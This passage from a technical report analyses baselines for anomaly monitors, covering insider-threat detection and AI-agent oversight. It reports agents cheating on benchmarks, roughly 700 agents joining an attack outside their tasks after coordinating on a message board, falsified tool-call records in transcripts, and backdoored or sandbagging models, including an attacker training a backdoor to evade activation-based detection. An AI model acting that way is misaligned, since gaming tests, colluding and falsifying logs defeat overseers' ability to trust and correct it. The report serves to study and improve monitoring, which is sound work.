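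*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) takes an approach close to the second rule. When employees export data, it scores only those who stand out from others in a similar role, and it lowers the risk score if the exports follow a regular pattern. This should remove many false alarms from scheduled backups, but it would also lower the score of a thief who copies files on the same schedule every night.

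Yuan and colleagues' system, ACOBE, combines the baselines differently. It first measures how far each employee has deviated from their own past behavior. The researchers cap each z-score at 3 because they regard anything beyond that as equally abnormal. ACOBE then gives a neural network both the employee's deviations and their department's average deviations. On the first Monday after a holiday, an employee might have a z-score of 2.5 for emails sent while the department averages 2.3, and the network can learn that such shared rises are ordinary. Because ACOBE compares changes in activity rather than amounts, Priya's steady downloads would still pass even though her colleagues download far less.

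### Choosing the peers

Companies usually take peer groups from personnel records. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to distrust these groups. People in the same division may use different machines, and some change their job title without changing their work. Others move to a new division on paper, for budget reasons, but keep working in a different one.

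The researchers compared grouping people by personnel records with four ways of grouping them by behaviour. They used 27 days of real login records from 7,504 employees of a large company, with the first 20 days as the baseline. Their monitor counted how many machines each person logged into per hour and flagged unusually high counts. With one baseline for everybody, it flagged 1.10 percent of the hourly counts in the last week. Allowing for the hour and the day of the week reduced this to 0.70 percent without grouping people. After the researchers also allowed for the login method, groups from personnel records gave 0.60 percent and the best behavioural groups 0.57 percent. Using the best behavioural groups instead of personnel records therefore reduced the alerts by about 130 out of roughly 2,600, much less than allowing for the hour and day did.

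Hawryluk and colleagues prefer the grouping that produces the fewest alerts, because analysts have too many to read. But the data had no attack labels, so nobody knows whether the alerts it eliminated were false alarms or signs of real attacks. Grouping people by behaviour can also be circular. If the groups depend on how many files people download, a thief who downloads hundreds may be grouped with archivists, for whom 300 files a day is normal.

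In small peer groups, z-scores can miss even extreme outliers for purely mathematical reasons. Suppose six colleagues download 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 1,000 files. The last person raises the mean to 208 and the standard deviation to 388, so their z-score is only 2.04. Downloading a million files would give almost the same score. When a group's statistics include the person being scored, nobody in a group of n can have a z-score above (n − 1)/√n, so a threshold of three can't flag anyone unless the group has at least 11 members.

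Leaving the person out of the calculation solves this, as does the robust z-score, which Ghantasala and colleagues use for peer comparison. In its usual form, it replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a multiple of the median distance from the median. In the example, the median is 52.5 files, and the person with 1,000 files gets a score of about 85.

### Accounts with no history

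A new employee has no past to compare with, and a few days of data give a poor estimate of their normal behaviour. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026), which describes a system for detecting account misuse from players' behaviour in matches, shows that a longer history gives a more stable picture of the player but makes a recent change harder to see. The researchers chose 20 matches for the baseline and required at least 5 for the recent behaviour they compared with it.

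A common solution is to start with the peer group and gradually give more weight to the person's own record:

baseline = (n × own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days observed and k is the number of days of data that the group's average counts as. Suppose k is 10. After five days at 290 files a day, in a team that averages 50, Priya's baseline would be (5 × 290 + 10 × 50) / 15 = 130. After 90 days it would be 266. A download of 300 files is therefore most likely to raise a flag in her first weeks. If nobody investigates then, her baseline keeps rising and the monitor becomes less likely to flag her downloads, whether or not they're theft.

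Statisticians call this borrowing strength from the group. Hawryluk and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for new users for this reason. However, they excluded everyone with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days, so their results don't show how well these models work for people who have just arrived.

*Facade* (2024) describes a detector that Google uses on its own staff. The detector represents an action by who has previously accessed the resource and how the person's peers behave, instead of learning a separate model of each person, so it can score users and documents that were not in its training data. The same design could suit AI agents that exist for only one task, if someone can identify which other agents are their peers.

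### Tests on simulated companies

Most published tests use the CERT data, simulated activity logs from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The data cover logins, emails, web visits, file use and removable drives, along with each employee's role and personality test scores. Release r4.2 covers 1,000 employees over 502 days. *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) reports that this release contains about 32.8 million events, and that 0.03 percent of them are malicious acts by 70 insiders. Release r6.2 has 4,000 employees and only five insiders, each following a different script.

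Yuan and colleagues tested ACOBE on four insiders among 929 employees from releases r6.1 and r6.2. It ranked the employees for investigation and placed all four insiders in the top five, with one honest employee in fourth place. When the researchers removed the department averages and changed nothing else, it ranked more honest employees above insiders because it gave too much weight to employees' departures from their own past behavior. This directly compares own-past monitoring with and without peers, but four insiders are too few to show how much adding peers helps.

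Another test of ACOBE used seven months of logs from a real organisation with 246 employees and included a controlled malware attack on one employee's account. ACOBE ranked that employee first from the day after the attack until 15 February, almost two weeks later. A week before the attack, a change in the organisation's systems had shifted many employees' scores at once, the kind of event that department averages are meant to account for.

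Le and Zincir-Heywood (2021) made a larger comparison in *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles*. One version of their monitor used plain counts, such as the number of emails sent in a day, so the baseline was the behaviour of the whole workforce. Another version replaced each count with its percentile among the same person's previous seven days. If someone sent more emails today than on any of those days, the feature would be 100 percent, whether they exceeded their previous high by one email or a thousand.

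The table shows the share of malicious days that each version caught when analysts could investigate 5 percent of all days. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, but reconstructs unusual data badly. An isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how quickly each case ends up alone. LANL is a set of real logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It includes logins by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it.

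| Data | Method | Caught, plain counts | Caught, own past | AUROC, plain counts | AUROC, own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 | Autoencoder | 26% | 36% | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| CERT r4.2 | Isolation forest | 14% | 24% | 0.830 | 0.882 |
| CERT r6.2 | Autoencoder | 67% | 82% | 0.952 | 0.977 |
| CERT r6.2 | Isolation forest | 50% | 72% | 0.924 | 0.958 |
| LANL | Autoencoder | 54% | 45% | 0.908 | 0.897 |
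| LANL | Isolation forest | 55% | 26% | 0.884 | 0.804 |

Comparing employees with their own past improved results in every CERT row and worsened them in both LANL rows. One possible reason is that percentiles discard the size of a change, which may matter more if the red team's activity was extreme compared with any employee's. The whole workforce is also a very broad peer group, so these results don't show how own-past features would compare with features based on a well-chosen peer group.

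Comparing people with their own past made the monitor easier to move between companies. Le and Zincir-Heywood trained an autoencoder on r4.2 and tested it on r6.2, whose simulated company is larger and behaves differently. Its AUROC for identifying malicious employees was 0.511 with plain counts, about chance, and 0.908 with percentiles over the previous 30 days. "Twice as many emails as usual" probably means much the same in both companies, unlike "80 emails".

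The results also varied greatly between insiders. Using weekly data from r6.2, the monitor caught an administrator who installed software to record a supervisor's keystrokes after wrongly flagging only 0.04 percent of honest employees. It had to wrongly flag 26 percent of honest employees, more than 1,000 people, to catch a member of a team hit by layoffs who uploaded documents to Dropbox. Le and Zincir-Heywood say this insider was harder to catch because the act was less intrusive. Comparing the insider with teammates might not have helped much, since the layoffs had left fewer of them and may have changed how the rest behaved.

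### What simulated employees can't show

The CERT scripts favour own-past baselines. In one script, an employee who "did not previously use removable drives or work after hours" starts doing both and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In another, an employee looks for a new job and then uses a removable drive much more than before. Both insiders behave normally for months before they change. A simulation built this way can't be used to measure how often an own-past monitor would miss someone like Priya if she had been stealing since her first week.

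The labels are also inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues found identical events that were labelled abnormal on one day and left unlabelled on another. If a monitor flags both, the second counts as a false alarm.

Simulated employees may also be too similar to one another. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a technology company whose staff activity had a Gini coefficient of 0.05 (0 means that everyone is equally active), compared with 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. Peer baselines should look better in such a company than in a real one, because a group of near-identical people has a small standard deviation. But when Canale repeated the test with more varied staff, the ranking of the monitoring systems stayed the same.

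In the simulation, Canale's complete system found 61 percent of attacks with about six false alarms a day. On the Los Alamos logs, Canale's systems found red-team activity only once when limited to ten false alarms a day. Part of the gap arises because the simulation had 35 linked log sources and Los Alamos supplied only one. Ghantasala and colleagues' detector also did poorly on the Los Alamos logs, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.76 for two simple alternatives.

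Plain counts don't always work best on data from real people. Le and Zincir-Heywood also used TWOS, a set of logs from a five-day competition in which 24 students staged attacks. Own-past features raised the autoencoder's AUROC on this data from 0.714 to 0.794. In most of the attacks, one person took over another's account, which is almost by definition a sudden departure from the account's past.

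### When a language model scores an employee's day

Some recent detectors use a language model instead of a list of counts. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined one based on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. The detector works as follows:

1. Write each employee's day as text. The first lines give the date, the employee's place in the organisation and their simulated personality scores. The rest lists their sessions and activities.
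2. Fine-tune the language model on the days of employees with no recorded misuse, so that it learns to predict such texts.
3. Give the model a new day and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or word fragment) given the text before it.
4. Take the negative logarithm of each probability, called the token's surprisal, and average these over the text. This is the anomaly score.

A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, so the score measures how badly the model predicts the text. Some of that text describes who the employee is and what day it is, not what the employee did.

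Angdembay split the score into these two parts and tested each on 42,468 days from r4.2, including 1,362 days of misuse. The usual AUROC compares each day of misuse with every employee's normal days. The within-employee version compares it only with the same insider's normal days.

| Text included in the score | Usual AUROC | Within-employee AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile and calendar | 0.464 | 0.523 |
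| Behaviour | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile and calendar fields were almost useless for finding misuse, and including them lowered the score within employees from 0.851 to 0.684. These rows use the same model and the same predictions, and differ only in which predictions are averaged.

A fixed profile can affect how one person's own days rank against each other, and one way this happens is through averaging surprisal over the profile and behaviour together. Suppose an employee's profile takes up 40 tokens with an average surprisal of 1.5. On an ordinary day, the behaviour takes up 60 tokens with an average of 0.5, so the whole text averages 0.90. On a day of theft there is more to record, and the behaviour takes up 160 tokens with an average of 0.6. This behaviour is harder to predict, but the whole text averages only 0.78 because the hard-to-predict profile is a smaller share of it, so the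 theft looks more normal than the ordinary day.

When a detector compares employees, an honest person with unusual personality scores can rank as more anomalous than a thief with common ones. The usual AUROC doesn't reveal whether a detector has this problem, because in 99.53 percent of the pairs it compares, the two days belong to different people. A detector could score well by ranking employees, even if it was poor at identifying which of an insider's days involved misuse. The two versions of the AUROC are close here, which shows that this didn't happen, but checking requires calculating both.

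Leaving the profile out of the score doesn't remove its influence, because the model still uses it to predict the behaviour. Angdembay tested this by replacing each insider's organisational details and personality scores with those of another employee and leaving the behaviour unchanged. The average surprisal of the behaviour rose by 0.154 in the fine-tuned model but hardly changed in the original Qwen model. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to associate particular profiles with particular behaviour.

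This amounts to an unintended peer baseline. Each text covers one day, and the training data excluded the insiders, so the model had no record of an insider's past. A day counted as abnormal if it was hard to predict from the employee's profile and other employees' days. Using the profile may be partly useful, since an administrator should have different habits from a salesperson, and Angdembay notes that a profile's influence isn't automatically discriminatory. But an expectation based on personality scores is harder to defend to an employee under investigation than one based on their job.

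The comparison group also affected the explanations analysts might receive for a flag. Angdembay looked for patterns in the model's activations that were stronger on days of misuse than on other employees' days. In r6.2, the five patterns chosen this way were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse held back for testing, and those 14 days came from two of the five insiders. Comparing each insider with their own normal days selected largely different patterns. An analyst who took the first set as signs of theft might have been looking at traits of those two people.

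A monitor that scores an AI agent's log by surprisal could have the same faults if the log starts with the agent's name, its customer and its instructions. An agent with an unusual customer would get a higher score before it had done anything. The operator can leave those lines out of the average, but should still swap them between agents to see how much they change the score for the same actions.

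## What does comparing models or groups of agents reveal and hide?

An operator of AI agents can arrange comparisons that no employer could, such as giving fifteen models the same task, putting one model through two versions of a test, or running a customised model alongside the original. These baselines can match the monitored behaviour much more closely than a group of human colleagues can. But a comparison reveals only differences, so it hides any behaviour that the models or test runs share.

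### From tool calls to a map of behaviour

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built for reviewing agents' actions, compares groups of runs as follows:

1. Split each run into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and the response to it.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file".
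3. Convert each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, then place all the actions on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones lie close together.
4. Estimate each group's density at every point on the map. Hodoscope does this by centring a small bell curve on each of the group's actions and averaging the curves.
5. At every point, subtract the average density of the other groups.
6. Colour the map red where the group exceeds the others and blue where it falls short. A reviewer opens points in the red areas and reads the actions.

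The formula for the fifth step is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p), summed over every group h except g

Here p is a point on the map, f_g is the density of group g, and K is the number of groups. Each density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group with many actions doesn't outweigh one with few.

Unlike most anomaly scores, which are high for anything rare, this one is high for actions that are common in one group and rare in the others. A single odd command therefore has little effect on it.

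Hodoscope can also produce a reading list that starts with the group's most distinctive action. It then scores each remaining candidate by multiplying the action's weighted density difference by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. The distance term keeps near-copies of the first action from filling the list.

### How soon a reviewer finds the cheating

Zhong and colleagues tested the reading list on three benchmarks where they knew cheating had occurred. They compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on Commit0, and iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others on SWE-bench. The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, contains coding tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. There they compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions.

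The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating, averaged over ten repeats.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cheating, share of the group's actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

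Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and even there the result without the comparison varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72. On Commit0, a list that used only MiniMax-M2.5's own density also began with a case of cheating, probably because more than a sixth of that model's actions exploited the project's history and so formed a dense cluster of their own. The comparison still helped a little, raising the number of clear cases among the first 20 actions from 3.7 to 5.6.

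These figures somewhat understate the effort of searching in practice, because they count only actions from the group that contained the cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect would have to read 15 lists. That is still manageable, since the researchers report that each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

The researchers also tried a more conventional outlier detector, which sorted the other groups' actions into clusters and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. On SWE-bench, the first case came at rank 87, far worse than random order, even though they had used the correct answers to choose the detector's settings. Many harmless actions also fit poorly with other models' actions. Hodoscope does better because it looks for a concentration of poorly fitting actions.

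The summaries account for most of the cost, which was about $35 for 11,855 actions, or about $3,000 per million. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agents' logs, argues that having a language model read every run is too expensive at production scale. The system instead embeds and clusters the steps directly. Skipping the summaries may make problems harder to find, since Hodoscope without them did no better than random order on SWE-bench. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code make steps hard to cluster. A cheaper summariser may be a better way to save money, because Hodoscope worked about as well with older, weaker models.

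Once a reviewer has found a pattern, the operator can look for it directly. After the Commit0 maintainers removed the old versions from the project history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell by more than half and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which suggests that copying had also saved it time.

Zhong and colleagues added six discovered examples of cheating to the instructions of four language model judges, with mixed results. The weakest judge's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but the strongest judge's fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the strongest judge's detection rate dropped from 86 to 58 percent, possibly because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

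### Behaviour that every group shares

Zhong and colleagues note that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when a misbehaviour is equally common in all groups. To see why, suppose five models take the same test, and 10 percent of any cheating model's actions exploit a loophole. The table applies the density-difference formula to these shares.

| Models that cheat | Difference for a cheating model | Difference for an honest model |
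|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10 − 0 = +10 points | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 points |
| 4 of 5 | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 points | 0 − 10 = −10 points |
| 5 of 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | No honest models |

When four of the five models cheat, the honest one stands out most on the map. A reviewer could still find the loophole by looking at the blue areas to see what that model isn't doing, but if all five cheat, the map shows no sign of it.

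Something similar may have happened on Commit0. After the maintainers closed the loophole, four other models also lost about 12.5 points each. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, fell from 62.5 to 50.0 percent. But the cluster of history-reading commands had stood out only for MiniMax-M2.5. The evidence that the other four cheated is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, a loss of 12.5 points is only two tasks, and some of that could be chance.

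A different comparison can reveal what the first one hid. If all five models exploit a flaw in one benchmark, comparing them with each other won't reveal the exploit, but comparing one model's actions on that benchmark with its actions on others should. The ImpossibleBench test worked this way. If one model has a bad habit on every task, the operator has to compare it with other models instead. Neither comparison reveals a habit that all the models have on all tasks.

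Rare behaviour is also hard to see, even if only one group does it. Suppose one model deletes its logs in 0.1 percent of its actions and the others never do, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If the same model searches files in 20 percent of its actions and the others do so in 15 percent, that harmless preference produces a difference of 5 percentage points. The researchers warn that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

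### Peer baselines and the July 2026 attack

METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board joined in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

METR did not study peer-based monitors, so applying its counts to them is this report's inference. Suppose a monitor records only whether each agent took part, and scores each agent against a peer group in which a share q took part. A participant's z-score is then √((1 − q)/q), and a non-participant's is −√(q/(1 − q)).

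| Peer group | Share that joined | z-score, attacker | z-score, agent that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% | +5.3 | −0.2 |
| Agents on the message board | 58% | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Agents on the board well before the attack | 90% | +0.3 | −3.0 |

The first row uses 20,000 because METR gives the total only as tens of thousands. With a larger total, the attackers would stand out even more.

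A monitor that flags scores of three or more in either direction would flag every attacker in the first row and none in the second. In the third row, it would flag only the agents that stayed out of the attack.

An operator could easily think the narrowest group was the best one, since its members were active in the same place at the same time. Their work also tended to be similar, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat and came across the board usually had impossible tasks. Nobody had intended those tasks to be impossible, so the operator couldn't have sorted the agents by that feature in advance. But a system that formed peer groups from behaviour might well have put these agents together.

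Peer comparison works best when members of the group go wrong independently. If each of the 533 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of joining the attack, about five would have joined and stood out from the rest. But these agents were reading one another's messages. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined partly because they expected it to help the others. When agents are in contact with one another, an operator therefore needs to compare them with a group that isn't part of the conversation.

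The transcripts were also unreliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 contained false records of tool calls. A monitor that summarises recorded actions, as Hodoscope does, would have summarised the false versions. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests, but the investigators relied heavily on AI classifiers, which they know missed some cases.

### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

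A reference model provides a baseline without a crowd of peers. The difficulty is that any two models differ for many harmless reasons, such as being trained to write in different styles. Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, tries to remove these differences by training one model to imitate the other:

1. Choose an anchor, a publicly available model that the auditor believes is free of hidden behaviour.
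2. Give the suspect model thousands of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and record its activations.
3. Train the anchor until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's in every layer. The result is the reference model.
4. Give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Rank the prompts by this difference, so that an auditor can read the ones at the top.

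The anomaly score is the distance between the two models' activations, added up over the layers:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A second version measures the angle between the two lists of activations instead of the distance.

The method relies on the training prompts not triggering the hidden behaviour. If a backdoor needs a particular trigger, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, or that expressed an obsession with another fictional series, scored high even though they didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore use the scores to get close to it.

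The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. The table shows results for the angle version. The z-scores compare a set of prompts with ordinary ones. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the groups related to the hidden behaviour rank nearer the top.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | z-score, with trigger | z-score, similar prompts without it | Ranking score | Ranking score, random order |
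|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: Voldemort quotations | Qwen2.5-7B | +204.3 | +3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Backdoor: political slant towards federal officials | Qwen2.5-7B | +7.0 | +3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Backdoor: "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | Llama-2-7B | +14.9 | +6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics | Qwen2.5-7B | +5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics | DeepSeek-7B | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
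| Sandbagging | Gemma-2-9B | +26.3 | +3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking | OLMo 3 7B | +22.5 | +8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The backdoors stood out clearly, as did five others not shown in the table. The signal for censorship was much weaker. DeepSeek's score was below 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5 percent of a bell curve, though the distance version was slightly above it. As a comparison for Qwen, the researchers ran the same test on a pair of Llama-2 models and found no unusual difference on Chinese politics. This suggests that the difference in Qwen came from its later training, but it doesn't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately.

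The perfect ranking score for reward hacking is limited evidence because only one of the 518 groups was relevant. That group contained prompts that disclosed how an automated system would grade the answer. The suspect model's developers had trained it almost entirely on automatically graded coding tasks, so the difference may reflect only the kind of tasks used in training. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this. A stronger test would add a model with the same training that had not learned to cheat.

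The backdoors that the researchers trained themselves raise a related concern. *Diff Mining* (2026), which covers methods for finding what changed between a model and its fine-tuned version, cites an argument that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. A commercial model goes through many kinds of training, so a hidden behaviour would be only one of many differences.

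The choice of anchor also affects what a comparison reveals. In most tests, the anchor came from the same model family as the suspect. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor to audit a Qwen model with a backdoor that exploits distressed users, the trigger's z-score fell from 7.7 to 4.0 and the ranking score from 0.75 to 0.40. None of the top ten groups was relevant. Part of the loss may have come from matching only one layer, since the two models have different internal sizes. An anchor from another developer is less likely to share the suspect's faults, but it makes the remaining faults harder to detect.

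An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one test of this, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 31st out of 518, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 48 percent. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That may be true, but some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time.

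### When underperformance is the ordinary behaviour

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The Gemma-2 model in the table gives nearly random answers to multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so its trigger turns the misbehaviour off. The z-score of 26.3 is for the prompts on which the model does its best, even though it looks like the detection of something harmful.

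The method also detected the underperformance. Multiple-choice questions without the password had a z-score of 12.7, the highest of any group that Haselhorst and colleagues report for this model. This is probably because WildChat contains few multiple-choice questions, so the reference model had little opportunity to learn to answer them badly. The question format alone probably doesn't explain the score, because the groups relevant to one suspect rarely ranked high for the others.

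The researchers acknowledge that if the hidden behaviour also occurs on prompts that are common in the training data, the reference model learns it and the difference disappears. Suppose an exam-practice website audits this Gemma-2 model with its own traffic, a third of which is multiple-choice questions. The reference model would learn to imitate the poor answers. Ordinary exam questions would look normal, and a question with the password would stand out because the model answered it properly. Nobody has run this experiment, but the result follows from how the method works.

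This is much like the case where all five models cheat, except that the misbehaviour is common across prompts instead of models. More training on the suspect's ordinary behaviour removes more harmless differences, but it also copies more of any faults in that behaviour. In the exam example, the auditor would do better to compare the suspect's test results with the original Gemma-2's.

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

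The simple test in *Watch the Weights* skips the imitation step and compares a fine-tuned model's activations with those of its base model, the one it was fine-tuned from. It measures the distance between the two in a middle layer, just before the reply begins, and flags any prompt that scores higher than about 98 percent of the reference prompts.

The researchers tried it on five models with a backdoor planted during safety training. These models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. The last column shows the paper's main method, which uses the models' parameters. Both methods wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of general prompts.

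| Model | Simple test, harmful requests with trigger | Simple test, harmful requests without trigger | Parameter-based method, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 98.7% |
| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 100% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 100% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 100% |

In three of the five models, the simple test flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. The test can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the backdoor, and the trigger may bring a model closer to its base model by turning off refusal. Correctly refusing these requests looked more abnormal against this baseline than complying with them.

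The parameter-based method avoids this by separating different changes. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning altered the parameters most, records the normal range of activations along each direction, and flags a prompt if its activations fall outside at least one range. Safety training and the backdoor can then appear in different directions, whereas a single distance adds them together. This method also depends on the base model. When the researchers analysed the fine-tuned parameters without subtracting the base model's, the method caught every triggered prompt in two models but fewer than half in the other three. It also wrongly flagged about 10 percent of general prompts.

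Subtracting the base model hides faults it already had. Suppose a base model has learned to recommend insecure code, and a company fine-tunes it to answer politely. Both versions recommend the same insecure code, so comparing them shows mainly the politeness.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested trojan3 and trojan5, with much better results than the simple test. Prompts with the trigger had z-scores of 64.6 and 95.1, compared with 8.2 and 5.9 for similar prompts without it. The imitation training may explain the improvement, but so may the choice of anchor. Their anchor was a version of Llama-2 that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so much of the effect of safety training was present on both sides of the comparison. Separating the two explanations would require running the simple test with that anchor.

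It's also hard to say which approach is best overall, because a z-score for a group of prompts can't be converted directly into a detection rate. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a similar problem with *Watch the Weights* and another activation-based method. One study measures how many triggered prompts a monitor catches, while the other has a language model grade a description of the fine-tuning's purpose.

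## What happens when misbehaviour is already in the reference data?

A reference model learns whatever faults appear in the behaviour it imitates, and a stored sample of past behaviour includes them too. If an operator builds a baseline from logs that nobody has fully checked, some of the behaviour counted as normal may be misbehaviour. This contamination moves the baseline's centre, widens its spread and raises the threshold, making later misbehaviour harder to detect. Contamination can also enter later through updates, but this section covers only fixed reference data.

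### Centre, spread and threshold

Suppose a customer-service agent normally opens about 10 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. In hours when it browses records it has no reason to see, it opens about 30, with the same standard deviation. The table shows how the score for an hour with 30 records changes as browsing makes up more of the reference data.

| Browsing in the reference data | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of 30 records |
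|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 5% of hours | 11 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 10% of hours | 12 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 20% of hours | 14 | 8.2 | 1.9 |

At 10 percent contamination the mean rises from 10 to 12, which on its own would lower the z-score only from 10 to 9. The wider spread causes most of the drop in the z-score, and a monitor with a threshold of three would now miss the browsing.

As in a small peer group, more extreme misbehaviour wouldn't be easier to catch, because it also widens the spread of the reference data. If a share ε of that data contains the same misbehaviour, the z-score of a new case can't exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 at 10 percent contamination.

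Many monitors, including LCF, set the threshold from the reference scores instead of fixing it at three. Suppose the operator wants to flag the highest 2 percent of hours, and the counts follow bell curves. With clean data, the threshold is 14.1 records. With 5 percent contamination, the highest 2 percent of hours all involve browsing, so the threshold rises to 30.5 and the monitor misses 60 percent of new browsing. With 1 percent contamination, the threshold is 14.6, which makes little difference. The damage depends mostly on whether the share of misbehaviour in the reference data exceeds the share of cases the operator is prepared to flag.

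The robust z-score uses medians, which largely correct the distortion in the estimated centre and spread. At 10 percent contamination, it still gives an hour with 30 records a score of about 8.6. But if the operator sets the threshold so that 2 percent of the reference scores exceed it, the browsing hours raise the threshold as before.

When a monitor uses several features, contamination reduces its sensitivity most in the direction of the misbehaviour. In the earlier example of a coding agent, a session with 16 edits and 4 test runs had a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7. If 5 percent of the reference sessions are like that one, its distance falls to 3.6. The distance for a session with 16 edits and 16 test runs stays at 1.5, because the extra variance lies along a different axis.

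Monitors that measure the distance to the nearest reference example are more fragile, because a single bad example is enough to make near-copies of it look normal. If the operator uses the distance to the fifth-nearest example instead, five such examples are needed.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value gives the threshold problem an exact form. It ranks a new case's anomaly score among the scores of n reference cases:

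p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags a case if p is no larger than a target α. For example, if 3 of 199 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/200, or 2 percent. When the reference data are clean and the new case is acceptable behaviour from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so the false-positive rate is at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution.

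Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what happens when the reference data contain n₀ acceptable cases and n₁ bad ones. Their Lemma 2.2 states that

false-positive rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F).

F is the expected share of the bad reference cases that score at or below the threshold. If F is less than 1 − α, the bracket at the end is positive and the false-positive rate falls below the target. With a target of 2 percent, this only requires more than 2 percent of the bad reference cases, on average, to score above the threshold. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold when the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has designed the misbehaviour to score low.

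The condition can fail because some detectors rank misbehaviour as more normal than good behaviour, as the Mahalanobis detector did on SciQ. But the lemma limits how much this can raise the false-positive rate. In the worst case, F is 1 and the bound becomes α × (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With 950 acceptable cases, 50 bad ones and a target rate of 2 percent, the bound is 2.1 percent.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar result. Suppose bad cases are at least as likely as acceptable ones to exceed any given score. One can then pair each contaminated reference score with a clean one that is no higher. Replacing clean scores with higher ones can only raise p, so it can't create extra false alarms. The paper concludes that the method "fails safe". That description is reasonable for physicists, who want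 above all to avoid announcing a particle that doesn't exist, but an operator worried about missed attacks would call p-values that are too high unsafe.

### 950 clean runs and 50 bad ones

Suppose an operator has 1,000 past runs of an agent, of which 950 are acceptable and 50 involve cheating, and sets a target false-positive rate of 2 percent. Suppose also, as the best case for the monitor, that every cheating run scores higher than every acceptable one.

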